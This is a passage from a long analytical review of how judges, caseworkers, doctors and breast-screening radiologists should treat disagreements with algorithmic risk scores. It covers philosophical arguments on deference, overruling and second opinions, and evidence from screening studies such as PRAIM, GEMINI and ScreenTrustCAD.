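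Workers therefore kept the gap well below the 18 points that the tool alone would have produced, but it was about as large as before the tool was introduced. The county never let the tool make these decisions alone. Fogliato and colleagues also found no significant change in disparities after the launch, though *Better Together?* cites two other evaluations of the Allegheny tool that found narrower racial gaps once workers had the score.

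A smaller gap is not necessarily better. If Black children in the county faced greater danger, investigating fewer of them could leave some unprotected. But if the records exaggerate the danger in families that agencies watch closely, the workers were right to resist the scores. Comparing accuracy might help settle this, but the result reversed when the analysis was corrected. The tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the corrected one. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

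### Why the results look better than in bail

The most convincing explanation for the Colorado trial's result is that the team had information that the tool did not have. The tool had only the family's history, while the team also knew the current allegation, which may reveal more about whether a child is in danger now. A bail judge at a five-minute video hearing has less chance to learn something useful that the tool lacks. But people can use extra information badly. The Douglas County teams also knew the current allegation, and nobody has checked whether they were right to dismiss the scores.

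A bail judge is supposed to consider the same risk that a pretrial tool predicts, but a child protection worker has to decide whether an investigation would help. In the Colorado trial, the agency had already investigated, within the past year, 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. A worker could accept such a child's score and still have a good reason to close the report.

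The Allegheny workers probably caught the mistakes because they could read records that contradicted the score. A working tool's errors are usually harder to find. If it gives a 35% risk of missing court to a man who would have appeared, his file may contain nothing that would alert a judge to the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged workers mainly against the tool's own corrected scores, so a worker who matched those scores did only as well as the tool would have done without the fault. The Allegheny result is therefore a good reason to keep someone reading the file in case the tool breaks down, but a much weaker reason to let that person override a correctly calculated score.

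Group discussion might also help, since colleagues can challenge a hunch that a judge sitting alone would act on, but there is little evidence for this. Larger teams in the Colorado trial did not clearly reduce harm more than smaller ones, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. Douglas County's decisions also required consensus, and its teams mostly found reasons to keep their original view. The timing of the score could matter more than team size. The Douglas County teams saw the score after forming a view, while the trial teams saw it before they had finished deliberating and could use it to decide what to discuss.

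The findings differ from those in bail partly because researchers compared different things. The study in the mid-Atlantic city compared judges who had a tool with the algorithm alone, while the Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. The most similar bail study to the Colorado trial is the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in which giving judges the score made no significant difference to their errors. The evidence that a score can help people decide is therefore more promising in child protection than in bail, but child protection has no test as direct as bail's of whether people should overrule a score.

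Such a test would be difficult because harm to children is harder to observe than a missed court date. Much abuse goes unreported, and many maltreated children never reach a hospital. Removals are easy to count, but they partly reflect the agency's own decisions, because it is more likely to remove a child whose family it has investigated. If researchers had measured bail outcomes this roughly, they might not have been able to tell that most judges were doing worse than the algorithm.

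## Should a decision-maker defer, overrule or ask for a second opinion?

Few organisations have measured how often their staff are right when they depart from a score, so most decision-makers have to decide disputed cases without that evidence. Philosophers and medical ethicists have discussed three general policies: defer to the algorithm, let the person overrule it, or ask another person. Most of this debate is about doctors, but much of it also applies to judges and caseworkers.

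### The argument for deferring

Doctors already defer to people who know more than they do. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more about scans and reads them more reliably. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if an AI system surpasses the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should adopt its verdict. Other considerations can outweigh a doctor's obligation to follow a better source.

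Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will be more accurate than experts and have more of the relevant information. The second assumption matters as much as the first. In a 2018 study they cite, a system that recommended referrals for eye disease had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. Clinicians came considerably closer to the system's error rate when they could also see the patient's history and notes. A specialist with the full notes therefore has less reason to defer than one who has only the scan.

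Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors. This is a good reason to check the evidence for a particular tool, but it doesn't refute an argument about tools that really are better. The objection also weakens as tools improve.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a less one-sided case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer and are about equally confident. Pozzi and colleagues quote them as calling deference "a reasonable choice", because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. On this view, those experts in effect outvote the dermatologist. But they labelled images of other people's skin and never saw this patient, and the algorithm has probably also learned any mistakes they had in common.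 Grote and Berens mainly argue that using such algorithms involves trade-offs, both in what doctors know and in what they owe their patients, and they do not recommend deference in every case.

### Should the algorithm's output replace the doctor's own reasons?

Even a doctor who regards an algorithm as an authority has to decide what to do with her own reading of the X-ray. Pozzi and colleagues quote the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's word is a reason both to believe something and to disregard one's other evidence about it. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Most people treat a railway timetable this way. If they remember the train leaving at 9.10 but read that it leaves at 9.20, they plan for 9.20 rather than averaging the two times.

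Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for treating a reliable AI in this way. In the earlier X-ray example, the 70% doctor and the 80% algorithm disagree about 38 X-rays in every 100. Suppose the doctor weighs the algorithm's prediction against her own judgement and overrides it in ten of those cases. If the ten are typical of the 38, she will be right in fewer than four of them, and overall accuracy will fall from 80% to about 77%. She would do better to set her own reasons aside, unless she can pick out cases in which she is more likely than the algorithm to be right.

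Lange rejects pre-emption, the view that a doctor should replace her own reasons with an authority's judgement, because the authority may not have considered everything she knows. Lange thinks this danger is greater with AI, because users who are impressed by a system's record and cannot see how it works may assume that it has already taken their facts into account. Human experts may also hesitate or contradict themselves when a case is beyond their expertise, while many AI systems give no such warning (though a calibrated probability close to 50% would be one). A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output also has no reasons to examine if something goes wrong.

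Lange's alternative is to treat the output as weighty evidence to be added to one's own. In practice, this means deferring unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- the case is outside the area in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

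When none of these conditions holds, Lange's rule has the same result as pre-emption, so the practical dispute is about the exceptions, two of which are easy to apply too broadly. A doctor who is about as reliable as the system could count herself as the comparable authority, which would release her from deferring whenever they disagreed. People also readily believe they meet the last condition. When a score surprised the caseworkers in Douglas County, they usually found something that the tool had missed. The condition would be safer if it required a fact that a colleague could check and that would change the decision.

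### Three objections to deference

An algorithm that is reliable on average may be unreliable for a particular patient. But if nothing is known to set that patient apart, the algorithm's record in similar cases is the best guide available. A doctor's confidence in her own judgement rests on the same kind of record, usually less well measured. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* therefore goes too far when it argues that published accuracy figures describe a test population and that nothing follows from them about an individual.

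The paper's better point is that one doctor's mistakes are mostly peculiar to that doctor, while a model can be wrong about a whole subgroup of patients in every hospital that uses it. If all the doctors defer, they may never record the disagreements that would expose the problem. A hospital can avoid this by having doctors write down their own diagnosis even when they follow the model's.

Another objection is that the doctor has to explain the decision to the patient. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) gives the example of a patient who has heard about rare side effects of a Covid vaccine. The doctor can explain where the risk figures come from and how far they apply to someone with this patient's history. Funer argues that she is entitled to advise the patient only because she can give such reasons. She may be unable to give them for an algorithm's recommendation.

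Supporters of deference reply that medicine often works without this kind of explanation. Funer cites the philosopher Alex London's example of lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works. "This system has been right more often than I have with patients like you" is also a reason, and many patients would accept it, but it would not satisfy a patient who wants to know whether the system took her kidney disease into account. Bjerring and Busch share this worry. Their main claim is that the obligation to follow a better but opaque system conflicts with the ideal of doctors and patients deciding together using shared information.

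Deference may also waste knowledge that doctors cannot put into words. Bjerring and Busch allow that such know-how might excuse a doctor from following a superior system. Pozzi and colleagues object that calling this an excuse already treats clinical experience as second-rate. But if a doctor cannot say what she has noticed, nobody, including her, can distinguish it from noise in a single case. Over many cases, a hospital could count how often doctors were right when they departed from the algorithm on instinct. That rate would probably vary from doctor to doctor, as it did among the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Doctors with a good record deserve more freedom to follow their instincts than doctors who have not been tested.

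### The argument for giving a person the last word

Someone has to answer for a decision to jail a man or operate on a patient. An algorithm cannot, because it has no stake in the outcome and blame does not affect it. It would also be unfair to hold a person responsible for a decision she had no power to change. On this argument, a person must always be able to overrule the algorithm. Pozzi and colleagues find this requirement in guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, among others.

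*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that most authors expect physicians to keep their authority and responsibility. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. These findings show what the profession is likely to accept, but they are weak evidence about what is best for patients, especially as the question stipulated that the algorithm was accurate.

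The argument from responsibility establishes who should decide, but not what they should decide. A judge with the last word satisfies it whether she always follows the tool or never looks at the score. Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines call for overruling an algorithm when necessary without specifying when that is, which leaves plenty of room for algorithm aversion. Defenders can reply that the guidelines were only meant to protect the power to overrule, and that professionals should judge when to use it. That is fair, and Pozzi and colleagues accept that the policy does not require people to overrule the system in every dispute. But this doesn't help the bail judge decide what to do when her estimate is 15% and the tool's is 35%.

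One version of the policy does include a test. Pozzi and colleagues describe the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio's view that people should override a system whose output does not reflect the moral reasons of those it affects. Under this test, a doctor would reject a recommendation for surgery that the patient does not want, but the test would not help her decide whether the patient has a tumour.

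Overruling an algorithm can also mean ignoring a correct warning. In 2015 staff at Alton Towers, a British theme park, overrode a computerised safety system on a rollercoaster, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues use this example because they know of little documentation of similar harm from overruling medical AI. The comparison is imperfect because a system that stops a ride when it detects something on the track is rarely wrong, while a predicted 35% risk that a man will miss court implies that he will probably turn up. The danger of ignoring a warning depends on how often such warnings are right and how much harm results from ignoring a correct one.

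Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, defend a more demanding form of the policy. They give the physician a "prerogative to be wrong" when she disagrees with an AI, because only she can take responsibility. But they hold that rejecting a plausible AI diagnosis without adequate reasons is as bad as ignoring a colleague's second opinion. In their view, she must justify the rejection because she is responsible for the patient, whether or not the AI is the better diagnostician.

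Requiring doctors to justify overriding the system answers the worry that having the last word lets them ignore evidence. But if they never have to justify deferring, deferring becomes the easy option. Kempt and colleagues expect some doctors to stop proposing rare diagnoses, which are more likely to be wrong, and others to wait for the system's answer and then agree with it. They are therefore wary of a proposal to show doctors the AI's diagnosis only when its expected success rate is higher than the individual doctor's. Yet those are the cases in which its advice is most likely to help. Pressure to defer is harmful if it stops a doctor from raising something they have noticed, but useful if it stops them from acting on a mistaken hunch. Asking for a short written reason for either choice would at least stop the paperwork from favouring deferral.

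### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose what they call the rule of disagreement. A physician first makes a diagnosis, and an AI system then makes its own. If the two match, the physician goes ahead. If they conflict, she must get a second opinion from another physician.

Kempt and Nagel begin with disagreements between two doctors. A physician whose colleague reaches a different diagnosis has to justify her own. The two can exchange reasons, and may find that one of them overlooked a symptom or that they need another test. An AI cannot exchange reasons. Arguing with it does not change its output, and if the physician adjusts its settings until the output looks sensible, the output only reflects her own view. An AI also cannot share responsibility for a mistake. Kempt and Nagel conclude that only another physician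 can responsibly resolve a disagreement between a physician and an AI.

Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems only half right. The physician would have to answer for the diagnosis herself, but the colleague's opinion would be as good a guide to the patient's illness as before. If nobody else were available and the colleague had been the better diagnostician, the physician might well be right to follow that opinion.

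Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that the rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive and works only if a second physician is available. Where there are no doctors, they think the need for care outweighs their worries about responsibility. They also acknowledge that the rule fails if physicians look at the AI's answer first and fit their own to it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, they suggest that a system could be designed to respond only after the physician has made a diagnosis.

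### Does agreement need checking too?

The rule starts from Kempt and Nagel's claim that a physician has no reason to think she might be mistaken when a second opinion agrees with hers. Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply in *Agree to disagree* that two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and can both be wrong. A physician who treats an AI's output as confirmation should therefore be able to explain why it confirms her judgement. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, they argue, the rule should require a second physician in both situations. Every case would then need two doctors as well as an AI, and diagnosis would take longer than before.

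Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement is not proof, but disagreement is riskier. In the X-ray example, the doctor is right in 90% of the cases where she and the algorithm agree and 37% of those where they disagree. With the shared errors considered earlier, the figures fall to 81% and 25%. It therefore makes sense for a colleague to review the disagreements, where the doctor is more likely to be wrong. The random checks that Tan, Sagan and colleagues recommend would address Jongsma and Sand's worry in a fraction of the time needed to check every agreed case.

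The rule also depends on an idealised picture of second opinions. Another commentary on *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* asks in its title whether physicians who request one are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic". Often they may not be. A busy doctor may ask a trusted colleague to glance at a scan, hear "looks fine to me" and move on. That answer is useful because of the colleague's record, and an AI's output can be useful because of its own record.

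Kempt and Nagel anticipate something like this objection. They reply that a second opinion is an assessment by an equal and should not be treated as just another piece of evidence. That is how second opinions ought to work, but the rule's advantage over deference depends on whether they work that way in practice. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore require the two physicians to discuss the case.

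Pozzi and colleagues raise two practical objections. Some patients, including the one with the embolism, cannot wait, and a second physician might recommend a third treatment. The first objection limits when the rule applies but doesn't refute it. A doctor can start the safer treatment and ask for a second opinion afterwards, though if no option is safe enough to start, she will have to decide alone. The second objection applies when there are more than two options. If a bail judge is choosing between release and detention, a colleague can only agree with the judge or with the tool. But when a third answer is possible, Kempt and Nagel don't say what happens next, except that they expect the two physicians to discuss it.

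### Can an AI really disagree with a doctor?

Kempt and Nagel deny that a clash with an AI is a disagreement between peers, because the AI gives no reasons. In the paper with Heilinger they are less strict. Kempt and colleagues divide conflicts into mistakes by the physician, malfunctions of the system, and disagreements in which neither side has made an obvious error. They illustrate these with three breast cancer patients:

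- The physician copies down the wrong treatment history, and the system gets it right.
- The system misreads an image and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who feels well.
- The physician sees no cancer and the system reports an early one, but she can understand how it might have reached that result.

Only the third conflict is what they call a meaningful disagreement, which requires that the physician can see the output as a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, even though she doesn't share it. Someone who hears a parrot say that it is raining cannot disagree with it in this sense, because the parrot is not interpreting any evidence.

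This weakens the argument for the rule of disagreement. Kempt and Nagel had objected that when a physician uses methods that show which features of a case most influenced an AI's output, she supplies the reasons herself. Kempt and colleagues accept that such interpretation is enough for a meaningful disagreement, and they let the physician resolve it on her own. A second physician is no longer essential, provided the first can explain her choice.

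The three categories are also easier to apply after a dispute than during it. A physician who has overlooked something will usually believe that the system has malfunctioned or that the disagreement is reasonable. She can start by rechecking the file and the image, which would have resolved the first two conflicts in the example.

Doctors can now type an objection into a language model and get an argument in reply, which weakens the claim that an AI cannot exchange reasons. But the reasons the model gives may not be what produced its first answer, and a model that changes its answer whenever a doctor objects is no better as a check on her judgement than a tool whose settings she can adjust. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compares how models respond when users disagree with them, which earlier research on deference to AI had neglected. A doctor can run a crude test by giving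 the model a bad objection as well as her real one. If it accepts both, its agreement is not evidence that her real objection is sound.

### Should a clash make the person less confident?

Suppose neither the person nor the algorithm is an authority over the other. Philosophers have written a lot about disagreement between peers, people who have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out what everyone owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and take $45 about as seriously, even if her answer was correct.

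Adam Elga gives a more general rule. When you and another party disagree, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you would have thought this, before looking at the case, if you had supposed that the two of you would disagree. For true peers that is 50%, which is why people call this the equal weight view. The rule also works for unequal parties. The doctor in the X-ray example should be only 37% confident once the algorithm contradicts her.

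Elga supports the rule by arguing that someone who favoured her own side in every dispute with a peer would come to believe that she had been right in most of them, and so that she had better judgement than her peers, without ever checking an answer. A judge who dismisses a tool because it often disagrees with her is making this mistake.

Thomas Kelly objects that this treats good and bad reasoning alike. Suppose the doctor has read the X-ray correctly and the algorithm has responded to a smudge. Kelly would say that the image still supports her diagnosis, so she has better grounds for confidence than someone who misread it. This is plausible as an account of who is justified, but it is hard to use, because a doctor who had misread the image would also think it supported her. The doctor needs evidence that would look different to her if she were wrong, such as a repeat X-ray.

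Christensen allows one kind of exception. If the friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other diner could reasonably assume that something had gone wrong and keep her answer. Similarly, a judge whose tool lists three earlier missed court dates for a man arrested for the first time can suspect a mix-up. The absurd output is evidence of an error, and she can recognise it as absurd without relying on her own estimate of his risk.

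Kempt and Nagel would not apply any of this to an AI, because they think peers must be able to exchange reasons. Pozzi and colleagues add that some of the usual tests for a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly make sense for a machine. But Elga's rule requires only a track record. If two equally reliable thermometers show 37°C and 39°C, a nurse should doubt both, although neither can explain its reading. An AI's inability to give reasons makes a disagreement harder to resolve, but it is no reason for the doctor to stay as confident as she was.

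In an experiment reported in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have cancer, together with advice from a real risk calculator. Without being told to, the doctors on average gave about equal weight to the calculator's estimate and their own, and conflict between the two did not greatly reduce the calculator's influence. The right weight depends on how accurate the calculator and the doctors were.

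A decision-maker can take a score seriously, become less confident in her own estimate and still override the recommendation. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a simple way to combine two peers' predictions that amounts to averaging their probabilities. The average of the bail judge's 15% and the tool's 35% is 25%, which is well above her first estimate but below the court's 30% threshold, so she would still release the man. To reach 30%, she would have to give the tool's estimate three times as much weight as her own. Averaging is a rough method because it doesn't account for what information the two sides share.

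### No single protocol

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine should not have a standard protocol for disagreements with AI. They think all three policies treat a disagreement as a contest that one side must win, and that this hides better options. A doctor might revise her view of how advanced a disease is, repeat a test, lower a dose or refer the patient to someone else. They also argue that an unresolved disagreement can be useful, because it shows that the evidence is uncertain and encourages caution.

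*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* compares following the algorithm, asking a second physician and letting the patient choose, and concludes that the right method depends on the clinical context. In a talk abstract published by Columbia University's Data Science Institute (2026), the surgeon and bioethicist Charles Binkley argues that who is right is only part of the question, because accepting or rejecting an AI's advice can have very different consequences for the patient and the doctor.

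Deferring, overruling and asking for a second opinion are better understood as defaults, with exceptions for the kinds of dispute that need them. Pozzi and colleagues are right that no single response suits every dispute, since a second opinion will not fix a wrong entry in a file and deference will not settle what a patient values. But few people defend the all-or-nothing policies that Pozzi's team criticises. Bjerring and Busch's obligation to defer holds only if nothing outweighs it, the guidelines on overruling protect the power to overrule without requiring anyone to use it, and Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors.

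Having no default also causes problems. Each individual then has to decide when to depart from the algorithm, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did this badly. Two similar patients could get different treatment because their doctors have different habits. And some disagreements have to be settled quickly. The man at the bail hearing will spend the night in a cell unless the judge decides to release him.

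Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot be expected to choose between two rival authorities they are not equipped to assess. That is a good reason not to ask a patient whether a scan shows a tumour, but she can say how much she would mind an unnecessary biopsy compared with a missed cancer. If the disagreement depends on that, her doctor needs to tell her about it.

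## What happened when breast screening sent disagreements to another reader?

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, a doctor who disagreed with an AI would consult a second doctor. Breast screening programmes have tried several versions of this, some on hundreds of thousands of women. In much of Europe, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so the programmes already have staff and procedures for settling disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), a case goes to arbitration if the two readers disagree about recalling the woman for more tests. Some centres also arbitrate every case in which both readers recommend recall.

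Screening also reveals outcomes that a bail court never sees. If the readers recall a woman, she has further scans and perhaps a biopsy, which usually show whether she has cancer. Women they clear are screened again two or three years later, unless symptoms appear first. A cancer that causes symptoms between screens is called an interval cancer. If the AI flagged a woman's earlier mammogram and the arbitrators overruled it, a later cancer is evidence that the AI was right.

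That evidence is imperfect. The later cancer may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram, and a correctly flagged cancer counts as a false alarm if it is not diagnosed during follow-up. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Only about 6 to 10 in every 1,000 women screened are found to have cancer, so most flags are false alarms, whether a person or an algorithm raises them.

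### The same radiologist looks again

The least demanding form of review is to have the person who has just made a decision reconsider it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied this in the German programme from July 2021 to February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. A radiologist using the AI first reads the mammogram without its marks. If she clears a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert shows her the suspicious area, and she accepts or rejects the suggestion. If she accepts, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists, including both original readers, decides whether to recall the woman.

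The AI rated 3,959 scans as suspicious enough for an alert. The alert appeared for the 2,233 of these that radiologists had cleared. They accepted 1,077 alerts, just under half. The conferences recalled 541 of those women, and 204 had cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably an overstatement, because every scan had two readers and the other reader might have flagged some of the cancers. The researchers also could not determine how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because that takes two to three years of follow-up.

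PRAIM also covers the opposite dispute, in which a radiologist was suspicious of a scan that the AI had labelled normal. Conferences discussed 8,032 such scans and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Deferring to the AI in all these cases would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall and missed 20 cancers. To justify the reviews, a programme would have to consider a missed cancer about 94 times as bad as a needless recall, even before counting the radiologists' time. The two disputes are not equivalent, because an alert was a much more selective signal than a normal label. The AI labelled 59% of the group's scans normal and rated only 1.5% suspicious enough for an alert.

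Overall, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. The comparison is observational because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan. Some preferred to use it for scans it had already labelled normal, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the difference comes from the adjustment for those choices. The adjustment passed several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which may never become dangerous.

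### A specialist looks

A radiologist who has just cleared a scan may be reluctant to change her mind, so other programmes have asked another reader to review it. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied this at 109 American sites, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. If she clears a scan that the AI scores above a threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviews it, a step the software company calls SafeGuard Review. A specialist who agrees with the AI discusses the scan with the original radiologist, who makes the final decision.

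Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 scans, or 8%. After the change, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, and the share of women recalled rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews, because the radiologists began using the AI for their own first reading at the same time. Most of the study's authors work for the company or own shares in it.

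If the reviews had produced the whole increase, they would have found about 207 cancers, one for every 81 reviews. They probably found fewer, because the AI aid can increase detection without a review. In an earlier experiment that Louis and colleagues cite, the aid alone raised the share of cancers that radiologists caught from 80.8% to 89.6%. That is a relative increase of about 11%, half the 21.6% increase at the American sites.

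The Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of review better. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, with arbitration where necessary. The AI also checked every woman's mammograms, but nobody saw its results until the routine process had finished. If the AI had flagged a woman for recall but the readers had cleared her, two or three arbiters looked at the scan again. Any cancer found by this extra review was therefore one that the routine process had missed.

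The arbiters reviewed 1,345 scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so one review had missed their cancers and another found them after the AI flagged their scans. Four is a small number, but it is a reason not to treat an arbiter's decision as final.

Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, about half the time of an ordinary reading, and three of the 11 cancers were found in these brief reviews. Longer reviews led to a recall more often, presumably because the arbiters spent more time on suspicious scans.

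De Vries and colleagues also simulated a way to offset the work of the extra reviews. If the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was clear, the total number of human readings would fall by 31% with one arbiter for each extra review, but by only 19% with three. The 11 extra cancers were found in live reviews, but these reductions were calculated on the assumption that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that no colleague would read most of the scans she cleared.

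### What consensus panels do with an AI's flag

Other programmes send cases flagged by the AI to the panel that already settles disagreements between radiologists. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI added 861 cases to the panel's workload of 1,403. The panel recalled 149 more women and found ten more cancers.

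Nine of the ten were invasive, and all nine had features associated with slower growth. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A programme that ignored its radiologists' flags and reviewed only the AI's would have missed these 13 cancers.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel discussed every scan that any of them flagged. The trial can therefore be used to compare how panels treat flags from people and from an AI. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) counted the outcomes in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

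| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled by the panel | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 263 of 1,858 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI only | 86 of 1,886 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 360 of 629 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 244 of 632 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 400 of 484 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, yet it found twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, but only 2.5% of them had cancer. The radiologists were evidently raising many of the same false alarms, so their agreement was weaker evidence of cancer than it seemed.

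The 22% is an average for the women the panel recalled after only the AI had flagged them. They probably had the most suspicious scans, so the figure doesn't show that the panel should have recalled many more. If the panel had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as those flagged by one radiologist, it would have recalled about 182 more. Those recalls would have needed to find six cancers to be as productive as recalls for one radiologist's flag, and nobody knows whether they would have. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caution that the panel may not have distrusted the AI. The signs of cancer in those scans may instead have been harder for a person to see. Interval cancers among the women the panel cleared should help to settle this.

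Four of these studies report how many reviews it took to find a cancer.

| Study | Share of women whose scans had a review | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | 0.9% | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 11 |
| Dembrower and colleagues, AI-only flags | 3.4% | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 99 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, AI-only flags | 5.6% | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |
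| de Vries and colleagues (GEMINI) | 12.4% | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |

PRAIM's reviews look far more productive, but this doesn't show that the same radiologist is a better reviewer than a panel. PRAIM's alerts appeared when one reader had cleared the scan, whereas the reviews in the other studies found only cancers that two readers had failed to flag or that arbitration had dismissed. PRAIM also reserved its alerts for the most suspicious scans. GEMINI used a lower threshold, so one woman in eight had a review, and these reviews found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, more than in the other two studies of AI-only flags. The comparison is rough because the women, the software and the screening intervals differed.

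### An arbitrator decides between a radiologist and an AI

In all these studies the AI's assessment was added to the usual human readings (a single reading in America). Programmes short of radiologists would like the AI to replace the second reader, with an arbitrator deciding when it and the first reader disagree. Warren and colleagues tested this using the old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres. They excluded about 9% of the women, nearly all because the AI could not read their scans, and replaced the original second reader's decision with that of an AI system made by Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated when the centre's rules required it.

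Practising readers made 8,732 arbitration decisions, 5,283 for the teams of one human and the AI and 3,449 for the original teams of two humans. The rest of the study was a simulation, and no woman's treatment depended on it. Records covering the 39 months after the screen showed which women had cancer. The table, calculated from the study's percentages, shows how many of those cancers each type of team flagged and how many were still marked for recall after arbitration.

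| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

By the study's main test, the AI could replace the second reader. After arbitration, the teams with an AI caught 49.2% of all the cancers and the human teams 48.0%. They correctly cleared 96.8% and 96.5% of the healthy women. The AI teams were therefore noninferior, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance, here five percentage points. (The detection rates are low because the study counts cancers that came to light up to three years later.)

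Before arbitration, the teams with an AI had flagged 70 more cancers than the human teams, but arbitration cut that lead to nine. Nearly all of the AI's advantage was in cancers that were found later, and the arbitrators dismissed most of the flags on those cancers. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the AI as a second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical of the AI, which wrongly flagged 3,124 healthy women. They overruled it for 2,307 of these women, but also for 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of those cancers had been found at the original screen, 28 appeared before the next screen and 52 were found at that next screen. About 96% of the decisions to overrule the AI were therefore correct, but 93% of all the arbitrated cases involved healthy women, so an arbitrator who cleared everyone would have been right 93% of the time.

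The arbitrators spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed, so overruling the AI was worthwhile unless dismissing a cancer is more than 25 times as bad as a needless recall. This ratio may understate how well the arbitrators did. Experts had marked where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so recalling these women might not have led to the cancer. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and marked nothing else, and the arbitrators still dismissed it.

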